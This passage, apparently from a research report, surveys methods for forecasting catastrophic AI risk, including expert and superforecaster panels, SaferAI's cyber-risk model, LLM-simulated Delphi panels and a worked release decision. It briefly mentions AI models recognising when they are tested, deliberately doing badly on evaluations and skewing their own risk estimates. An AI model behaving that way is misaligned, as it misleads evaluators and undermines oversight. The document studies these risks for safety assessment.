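Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also questioned a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outdo all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. So the superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts, at least on this question. Both dates may still be too late, since the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent test results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

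In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel's experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 0.35% and 5%. The institute recruited the two groups separately, so the lower figure for 2050 doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

Another panel, surveyed in late 2025, gave far higher probabilities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in a Delphi study led by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion and severe damage to democracy or privacy, which could explain most of the difference.

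Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if an analyst could identify the best expert, that expert's forecast would still span a wide range.

### Specialists or generalists

The case for specialists is that they know more about what could cause an unprecedented event. The AI experts' better forecasts of AI progress support this. Generalists are trained to state calibrated probabilities and to ask how often similar things have happened. That protects them from being swayed by a vivid story about how a disaster could unfold, and may explain why superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial more accurately.

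The generalists' habits also have a weakness. Superforecasters earned the title on questions where things often stay as they are, which was also true of many of the tournament's settled questions. Someone who always expects slow change would do well on most such questions but badly on the most important one.

People may also become specialists in a danger because they already fear it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and 900 think the chance is 0.1%. If half the worried students and 1% of the others go to work on AI safety, a survey of the resulting 59 specialists will find a strong consensus, with 50 of them saying 10%, although none of them has learned anything about the risk.

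The tournament shows signs of such selection. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Selection makes the experts' agreement weaker evidence than it looks, although they can still be right, because people might join a field after correctly noticing a danger. Researchers could learn more by recording what people believe when they enter the field and following how their estimates change, or by questioning specialists who entered it for unrelated reasons.

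The two groups were equally accurate overall in the tournament, and each did better on some subjects, so neither group's record justifies ignoring the other on extinction. An analyst who needs a single figure could combine both groups' estimates and report each group's estimate beside it.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they see three ways a forecaster could provide one:

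- **Past cases.** An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Extinct animals and the industrial revolution tell us little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.
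- **A record of accuracy.** A good record on elections does not qualify someone to forecast an alien landing, and ordinary scores barely register mistakes about very small probabilities.

They also point to the spread of answers in the tournament. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. At least a quarter of the experts were therefore below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, so although experts tended to be more worried than superforecasters, not all of them were.

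Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how little can be learned from forecasters' scores by imagining two forecasters. The first always states the true probability, and the second does too, except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of a better logarithmic score than the second, and about a trillion for a better Brier score.

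Those totals depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1 question in 100 concerns a risk below 1%. If they answered the same questions, and every true probability was below 1%, about 1,400 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score, and about seven of the events would occur. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates the risk of ordinary rare events, but they would still have to assume that the same people exaggerate the risk of extinction.

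Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, because of selection and because worried people reinforce one another's views. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify it. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead and do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

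*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating probabilities lets others track who is accurate about AI progress, and that probabilities can complement scenarios and verbal predictions. Tracking accuracy is a good reason to publish forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but stating a probability doesn't make anyone accountable for a forecast about 2100.

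A reader of the original essay made the more damaging objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. The reader added that policies should also be tested against the possibility that the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly against treating 3% as a measurement, but that isn't a reason to treat the risk as zero. Their rule about who has to justify what is a political principle, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting.

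### Partial tests

#### Conditional forecasts

After the tournament, the institute asked participants for a conditional forecast, the probability of extinction by 2100 if AI systems could cheaply replace human labour of every kind by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% under this condition, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

Such answers let an analyst check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who gives 0.225% overall and 1% if such AI arrives can't consistently think its arrival is more than about 23% likely, since 0.225% is 22.5% of 1%. If they later thought it 60% likely and kept the 1%, their overall estimate would have to be at least 0.6%. If the condition is met, an analyst can also check whether people revise their estimates as they said they would, which they may not have done after the virology test. Neither check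 can establish whether the 1% was correct.

Conditional forecasts also don't directly measure what a policy would achieve. For example, governments might restrict AI only after a frightening accident. Forecasters could then reasonably assign a higher risk to a future with restrictions than to one without them, even if they believe restrictions reduce the risk.

#### Smaller harms and early signs

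*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a new project by the institute in which AI models forecast harms from AI, ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of humanity. Forecasts of the smaller losses can be checked against what happens, and Harford thinks we might learn something from them about the larger ones. The models forecast a chance below 0.5% that AI will kill about a billion people by 2030, and below 5% by 2050.

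The reasoning resembles the Dutch dike study, which tested experts on floods of 2 metres before relying on them for floods of 3.5. This reasoning works if small and large harms have the same causes, but a thousand deaths from faulty medical software would be little evidence about whether AI systems could seize power. AI models can answer the thousands of questions needed to measure skill at small probabilities, which no human panel could do. However, they were probably trained on the published human forecasts, so their agreement with those forecasts only weakly confirms them.

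#### Predicting another group's answers

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, gives them a reason to think hard about questions that won't be settled in their lifetimes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it on questions with checkable answers, randomly assigning forecasters to different rewards. Forecasters rewarded this way were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

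In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The top fifth was only five people, so this is weak evidence that better judges are less worried. Superforecasters also scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The method can show that someone understands what other people think, but if those people all share a mistake, a forecaster can score well by repeating it.

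#### The questions for 2030

The tournament's next large set of questions will resolve in 2030, as will most of those from the adversarial collaboration. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight, and whether their views of the long-range risk differ from the rest. The institute leaves open how far a group that turns out to be right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about 2100.

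## How AI risk is judged now, by developers and outside panels

Forecasts that will be settled in 2030 are little help to a developer deciding this month whether to release a model, so developers mostly start by testing what the model can do, which is a narrower question. According to Jackson and colleagues, 16 developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that define dangerous levels of capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes these frameworks as sets of if-then rules, in which the developer adds certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level.

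### From test results to a decision

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compare four kinds of evidence about a model:

- A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that testers can give to any model.
- In red-teaming, experts try to make the model behave harmfully.
- An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model, as the trial with laboratory novices did.
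- Incident reports describe real events in which an AI system contributed to harm.

Red-teaming and uplift studies are considered the most comprehensive methods, but both are expensive, apply to only one model and soon go out of date. Incident reports are still too scarce to analyse statistically. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, which helps explain why assessments rely on them so heavily. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

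Anthropic reports its models' scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. During 2025, those scores rose from about 20% to 60%. That is a large gain in capability, but it doesn't mean that the newer model would cause more harm, let alone three times as much. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought benchmarks were most useful for showing that a capability exists. Most tests use controlled, simplified conditions, whereas real attackers choose their targets and change tactics, and defenders respond. The experts also worried that models might recognise when someone is testing them, that developers under-report results, and that nobody can compare developers' results without a standard reporting format.

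Even complete test results would not show how a developer had weighed them. Some frameworks set a threshold at "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues object that such wording is too vague to enforce consistently. A reader can't tell from it how much uplift is meaningful, or what the developer should do if a model does well on a written test but an uplift study finds no effect. In lens model terms, the developer may disclose the cues but not their weights. Policy capturing is unlikely to recover those weights from past decisions, because a developer releases too few models.

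A developer can also ask its own staff how much a model speeds up their work. Staff use the model on real projects, which no benchmark reproduces. But the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, so a staff survey is better evidence of how much employees think the model helps than of how much it does. Employees also have a stake in the release, and colleagues who have seen the same demonstrations may share the same mistake.

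It is unsettled who should make the final judgement. Some experts at the workshop wanted developers to produce at least a basic model of the risk, which outside evaluators could challenge using their own information. They also warned against letting an organisation audit a developer to which it had sold services.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

When a developer announces that it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, it doesn't give a probability. The developer might use the phrase because it has done little testing. If a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts, the upper 95% limit on its success rate is 26%, so the developer can't rule out a success rate of one in five. After 300 failures and no successes, the limit would be 1%. Another developer might use the phrase because its model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, though only in a simplified setting.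 The first developer might think its model is 2% likely to be dangerous, and the second 60%.

The phrase makes more sense as part of a rule for deciding. If safeguards cost $1 million and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost $50 million, the safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. A developer following this rule doesn't need to know whether the chance is 5% or 50%, but the difference matters to people deciding whether the safeguards are strong enough or whether the model should be released at all.

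A statement that something can't be ruled out also can't be scored, because it is consistent with any outcome. If a developer instead gave each of 20 models a 10% chance of having some capability, and later tests found it in ten, the developer's estimates would look much too low.

### From test scores to expected damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues, who work mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, have a six-step method that replaces such statements with an estimate of harm. They have applied it to cyberattacks.

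The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists they used gave 560 combinations, which they narrowed down by favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. The cyber report covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to spying by the most capable states. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in the size of the target, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

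The second step is to break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected yearly damage. The probability of success is itself found by multiplying the probabilities of getting through each step of an attack, such as gaining access and then stealing data. The analysts take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

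The third step is to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. These baseline figures come from incident data, case studies and security companies' reports, and one expert reviewed each scenario. To test the review process, the researchers sent one reviewer 12 probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which shows that he read carefully and could spot planted errors, but he may have shared any mistakes the researchers made in the other nine.

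The fourth step is to choose an indicator for each factor, usually a benchmark, and rank its tasks by difficulty. The analysts ranked Cybench's tasks by how long the fastest human team took. Their other benchmark, BountyBench, consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several of the scenarios depend on it.

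In the fifth step, experts link benchmark performance to real-world risk. They look at a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times in ten. They then estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that model. Once they have done this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the analyst can draw a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor, such as the probability of writing working malware. The experts follow the IDEA procedure, including its four-question format.

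Most of the judgement is made in this step, and the method makes it visible, so someone who disagrees with the result can find the task and factor on which they differ from the experts. This is an advantage over announcing only whether a threshold has been crossed.

The last step is to combine the answers. Here is an invented example for a single expert, with three steps in each attack:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
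|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Probability of success | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2% | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $59.4 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage nearly triples. A developer that looked at each effect separately might have dismissed them all as small.

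Each expert gives a range for each factor, so a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together. Each draw uses only one expert's ranges, with every expert used equally often, to preserve the links between an expert's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. The first expects damage to rise 16-fold and the second expects no rise, so the average is 8.5 times the baseline. Averaging their answers for each factor before multiplying would give 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 times the baseline.

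The method gives every expert equal weight. The experts do some simple calibration exercises, but their scores don't affect their influence on the result.

### What the cyber panel found

For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Murray, Quarks and colleagues report that the experts differed greatly in how confident they were. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Their estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark task became harder.

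The last result matters most for new models. Experts agree least about the effects of models more capable than any that attackers have yet used, and these are the models a developer has to judge before release. They agree most about models that can solve only easy tasks, whose effects are also the easiest to observe.

The human panel covered only one scenario, so the results for the other eight depend on estimates by language models simulating experts. One human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. Expected damage was significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

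These estimates assume that attackers can use all the model's capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified a model that anyone can download. They therefore don't measure the risk from a model released with working safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and hope publishing them will help experts find out where they disagree.

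#### What the calculation leaves out

Analysts using this method might be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year, yet think a loss that large is unlikely next year. For example, if there is a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $200 billion and otherwise no damage, the expected damage is $2 billion a year, but on average 99 years out of 100 will have no damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe only uncertainty about the average, and that this probably understates the total risk when a few very large losses dominate. They recommend modelling such losses separately.

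The calculation also treats some related factors as unrelated. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably try, but the cyber model doesn't link the two. Adding such links soon becomes impractical, because ten factors have 45 pairs that might be correlated. A mistake in the tests would affect every factor at once. For example, if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately does badly, all the estimates of uplift will be too low.

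Some scenarios are also missing, just as the landslide was missing from the dam engineers' tree. The workshop's experts suggested treating many current results as lower limits on the risk. A lower limit can't show that an AI model is safe enough to release, but it can help a company decide which defence to improve first, especially if several different risk models rank the defences in the same order.

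Some of the estimates can be tested. Murray, Barrett and colleagues want to publish predictions for uplift studies before the results are known. They also say one of their models predicts that, once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough for security companies to notice. If no rise appears, the estimates will need revising, but a rise would be harder to interpret because AI models and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

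### A panel on 24 risks

While the cyber method covers one scenario in detail, the Delphi study led by MIT researchers covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Its 272 experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

Answers like these show which risks worry the panel most, and a government could use them to decide what to investigate first. But no one has checked them against how often the events happen. The panel's consensus is also weaker evidence than the number of panellists suggests, because of how they were selected, because they have read much of the same work, and because Delphi rounds push them towards agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts applies to most of these risks too.

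The separate figures also can't be combined into an overall risk without knowing how much the risks overlap. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 would result from the same event, the chance is 10%. A long list of risks above 10% therefore doesn't show that a catastrophe is almost certain, though readers may assume it does.

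The panel's estimates are at least partly testable. 18 risks, each with a chance above 10%, should on average produce about two catastrophes by 2030, whether or not the risks overlap. If none occurred, that would be evidence against the panel, though not strong evidence if the risks share causes. Somebody would also have to decide whether damage to democracy or privacy was severe enough to count, and experts who disagreed about the forecast might disagree about that too.

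### Language models in place of experts

Few people know enough to make the estimates these methods require. The workshop's experts thought useful estimates required deep knowledge of both AI and the field under threat, and that people with both are even rarer than specialists in either. The shortage is probably worse in biology than in cybersecurity, whose specialists already work with software. Even qualified people need up to a month of part-time work for a single cyber scenario. Skilled general forecasters might fill some of the gap, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much a model would help with one technical step of an attack.

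In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for a panel of human experts. They gave one model five roles, such as malware analyst and former intelligence officer. The simulated experts then followed the Delphi procedure, which takes language models minutes instead of the three or four months it typically takes people.

Nobody knows the true probability that an attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their simulated experts on a question with a known answer. They hid one AI agent's score on a benchmark and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other scores and descriptions of the agents. The third benchmark, CyberGym, tests whether agents can write code that exploits known software flaws. The table gives the correlations between estimated and actual scores.

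| Benchmark | Scores to estimate | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.1 | With agents and benchmark anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 0.94 | 0.92 | about 0.82 |
| Cybench | 16 | 0.95 | 0.87 | near zero or negative |
| CyberGym | 12 | above 0.94 | above 0.94 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The last column shows that the models used the information they received. Their estimates became worse when the agents and benchmark were not identified, and for Cybench they were almost useless. BountyBench was easier to guess because each agent has three scores, so the numbers alone reveal a pattern. The samples are small. With 16 scores, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 0.95.

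The task is also very different from judging a risk. In one example, a simulated expert estimated an agent's score by reasoning that its underlying model was weaker than one product and stronger than another. That requires knowledge of AI products, but not of how criminals choose victims or how hospitals defend their computers. High correlations also don't establish that the estimates are calibrated.

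#### Agreement with human panels

In a second check, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated experts with two human panels from an earlier study. Each panel had estimated the probability that someone with access to an AI model could develop working malware, given the hardest Cybench task the model could solve. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. Lorenz and Fritz find this encouraging, but GPT-5.1 must have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which panel was more accurate.

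Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were on average 12.8 points higher than the first panel's. In the cyber report, simulated experts closely matched human experts on probabilities but often gave much lower figures for quantities, and so a lower total risk. The gap widened for more capable AI. An analyst therefore can't correct simulated estimates by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The simulated experts in the cyber report were also less uncertain than the human ones, especially about highly capable AI. This is concerning because human experts' ranges are usually too narrow already. One cause may be that the simulated experts differ little from one another. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five roles with five copies of a general forecaster, the average estimates changed by only 2 or 3 points. They conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than the roles. The result may also mean that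 five roles played by one model supply little more information than one. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, for example, the five would be worth about 1.1 independent experts.

#### What remains untested

Neither check compares an estimate with the outcome of a real attack, or tests estimates of how many people would attack or how much damage they would do. Human and simulated experts differ most on those two factors. Both checks concern cybersecurity, and Lorenz and Fritz say the method needs separate tests in other fields before anyone relies on it there. Biology would be a demanding test of the method, because much of the relevant skill lies in laboratory work that people seldom write down.

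Jackson and colleagues also warn that language models would be helping to judge the danger of systems like themselves. A model that had learned to behave differently during tests might give misleading estimates of risk. Even without such behaviour, a model trained on published opinions about AI risk will tend to repeat them, including mistaken ones.

Simulated experts are more useful for testing how a risk estimate responds to its inputs than for producing the final estimate. An analyst can query the same model hundreds of times, changing one piece of evidence to see how much the total changes, which would exhaust a human panel. If the total depends mainly on the number of attackers, the human experts can spend their time estimating that number.

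### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how to meet them. The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the Code asks companies that sign it to do both risk modelling and risk estimation. Modelling means tracing how a capability could lead to harm, and estimation means judging how likely and severe the harm would be, so companies need more than test scores to do either.

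Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" modelling methods but doesn't define them, and researchers have not agreed on any. A company might submit a full calculation like SaferAI's, or a few written scenarios with rough likelihood ranges. California's SB 53 also largely leaves the method to developers, though it requires them to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

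Regulators of older technologies can be more exact. The US aviation authority requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can support such a claim with records of part tests and of millions of flights. An AI developer that gave such a figure today would rely mostly on expert judgement, and another developer following the same Code could reach a very different figure for the same model.

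## A procedure for a safety team judging one AI model

A developer that wants to replace "cannot rule out" with a number could combine the methods from the earlier sections. The people and numbers in the example below are invented. A company must decide whether to release a model, and its safety team wants to know the chance that the release will lead to a very costly cyberattack within a year.

### Fixing the question

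The team defines the event as at least one cyberattack, anywhere in the world, that causes more than $10 billion in losses in the 12 months after the model's release. It also names the published loss estimates it will use to decide whether the event happened. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest 12 months because it may fit companies' yearly business cycle, but note that this horizon leaves out slower dangers, such as a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

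A forecast is easier to check when it specifies a fixed loss and date, but people can still dispute whether the event meets its other terms. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, but someone will have to decide whether AI drove the event. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which drew 67 forecasters, also depended on who was responsible and how much disruption counted. The team avoids these disputes by counting every attack above the fixed loss, whether or not AI played a part, and comparing the chance of such an attack with and without the model's release.

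This definition misses harm that builds up over many incidents. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti point out in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) that cybercrime does its damage this way, while companies' safety frameworks typically concentrate on single large events. A model that made a million small frauds possible would not affect the team's estimate, so the team needs a separate question about total losses.

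The team also needs to define the comparison, which here is the case where the company withholds this model but everything already on the market stays available. Koessler and colleagues warn against counting models that competitors are expected to release, because each company could then use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

The team puts the baseline rate at 0.05 qualifying attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If attacks happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r), or 4.9% at this rate. Most records of past attacks predate criminals' widespread use of AI, so the team has to include an allowance for the models criminals already have.

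Before anyone estimates the effect of the release, the company sets a limit of 10 percentage points above the baseline, for a total of 14.9%. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. They also recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The limit should be stricter if it covers only one of several dangers. The US aerospace industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

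### Splitting it up

The team estimates how much the release would multiply each of three factors: the number of groups able to attempt such an attack, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, and the chance that an attempt causes the full loss. As with the dam, the parts are easier to judge than the total, and the team makes each estimate taking the earlier changes as given.

The question also has to describe the safeguards on the released model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues assumed full access to a model's abilities in their estimates, and they suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get that access. They also left out improvements in defence. The team's judges should consider these improvements, because defenders will be able to use the new model too.

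Multiplying a baseline works only if the baseline is above zero. The *Threat Modeling* page of GovAI, an AI policy research centre, lists a 2026 report by van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. To be catastrophic, an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. For an event like that, judges would have to directly estimate the rate of attacks with the model available.

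### Choosing the judges and taking their estimates

The panel consists of an insider who has tested the model and knows what it can do, an outside cybercrime specialist who knows how criminals work, and a general forecaster who is used to stating probabilities. A real panel should be larger, but recruiting takes time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

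The panel follows the IDEA procedure, in which members estimate privately before and after a discussion, so that nobody can copy a senior colleague. The moderator has no stake in the release. In the forecasting tournament that Hanea and colleagues analysed, most participants became more accurate after discussion, and those who commented and shared sources more were more accurate. The tournament had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice. Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether discussion works as well among people who seek status or guard information, which could well happen inside a company.

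Researchers disagree about whether the same people should estimate every factor. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to different assessors, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total towards a convenient answer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues keep the same group throughout, because estimating one factor helps with the next. The team does the same, and relies on outside judges to limit the insider's influence. These are the revised answers:

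| Judge | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of full loss | Rate multiplied by | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.4% |
| Forecaster | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 10.0% |
| Outside specialist | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 36.2% |

### Capturing the judges' policies

The team can use policy capturing to find out why the judges differ. Some weeks before the decision, an analyst writes 40 profiles of imaginary models, which vary independently in five cues:

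- the model's score on a benchmark of software flaws
- how long red-teamers needed to get past its safeguards
- whether an uplift study found an effect
- how many people have access
- how quickly the company detects misuse

The judges see the profiles one at a time in random order, with eight profiles appearing twice. For each profile, they estimate how much releasing that model would multiply the rate of qualifying attacks. The team presents the profiles this way because Murray, Quarks and colleagues suspect that seeing all the benchmark tasks together encouraged experts to give steadily rising estimates.

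The analyst then regresses the logarithm of each judge's answers on the cues, so that each weight can be read as a multiplication. The invented results for three of the cues might look like this:

| Change in the profile | Insider | Forecaster | Outside specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score 20 points higher | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | × 1.8 |
| Safeguards fail in an hour instead of a week | × 1.1 | × 1.6 | × 1.7 |
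| Uplift study finds an effect | × 1.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.1 |
| Correlation between repeated answers | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The insider and the specialist each judge consistently, but the specialist relies on the benchmark and the insider on the uplift study. They should therefore discuss whether a model that solves benchmark tasks would help criminals against real defences. The forecaster gives different answers to the same evidence, so averaging several of the forecaster's judgements of the same case would help more than further discussion.

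Such checks would probably find answers worth questioning. In the panel that Murray, Quarks and colleagues ran, one expert gave the same estimate for a factor however difficult the benchmark task was. Another gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Either answer could have been deliberate, since an expert may think a benchmark is irrelevant, but an analyst who notices it can ask the expert.

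Forty profiles give only rough estimates of a judge's weights. If a formula explains 80% of the variation in the judge's answers, and the weights are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the margin of error on each weight is about 0.16 either way. Small differences between judges therefore mean little. The exercise also can't show whose weights are right, because the imaginary models have no outcomes to check them against.

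### Seed questions that resolve within weeks

The main question will take a year to settle, but the company is still testing the model, and the judges can forecast results that nobody has seen yet. They give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for questions such as these:

- Of 50 recently repaired software flaws, how many will the model exploit in next week's test?
- How many hours will an outside red team need to get past the safeguards?
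- How many of the 40 volunteers using the model in this month's uplift study will break into a practice network?
- How many newly exploited flaws will a public catalogue add next month?

Lorenz and Fritz similarly checked their simulated experts against hidden benchmark scores. Anyone who will run a test or has seen its early results should not answer the question about that test.

The first three questions all depend on how capable the model is, so a judge who overestimates its capability will probably get several wrong for the same reason. They also do little to test whether a judge understands criminals. The fourth question helps test this, and the analyst should include more like it.

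The team decides in advance to weight the judges equally if fewer than ten results have arrived by a set date, or if removing any one result changes which judge has the most weight. It does the same if the seeds cover only the model's abilities while the judges disagree mainly about attackers. Equal weights are probably almost as accurate as performance weights, since performance weights improved accuracy only slightly in Hanea and colleagues' own data, and the improvement was not statistically significant. In the illustration only six results arrive in time, so the judges get equal weight. The company can keep the six scores and add to them at the next release.

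### From three answers to a decision

The mean of the three probabilities is 17.2%, which is 12.3 points above the baseline and over the limit. The median is 10.0%, which is 5.1 points above the baseline and well under the limit. If the company could choose between the mean and the median after seeing the answers, it could choose whether the model passed. The team had chosen the mean beforehand because it thought any of the judges might be right.

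The analyst then changes one input at a time:

| Change | Mean | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 12.3 points |
| Baseline rate of 0.02 a year | 7.6% | 5.6 points |
| Baseline rate of 0.1 a year | 29.6% | 20.1 points |
| Specialist accepts the forecaster's figure for groups | 13.3% | 8.4 points |
| Specialist accepts the forecaster's figure for attempts | 15.2% | 10.3 points |
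| Specialist accepts the forecaster's figure for the chance of full loss | 11.4% | 6.5 points |
| Insider left out | 23.1% | 18.2 points |

The baseline affects the result as much as any of the judges' estimates about the model. If it came from a single qualifying attack in 20 years, a standard calculation would give a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.28 attacks a year. Among the three factors, the chance that an attempt causes the full loss has the largest effect, so the team should study that first, for example by testing the model against a well-defended practice network. The weights matter too, because the mean would be under the limit if the specialist's weight fell below about 25%, with the rest split equally between the other two.

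Exceeding the limit need not automatically block the release. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine a decision by themselves. They suggest that exceeding a limit could instead require the company to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests. In the illustration, the company must add safeguards or test further, and then the judges estimate the risk again.

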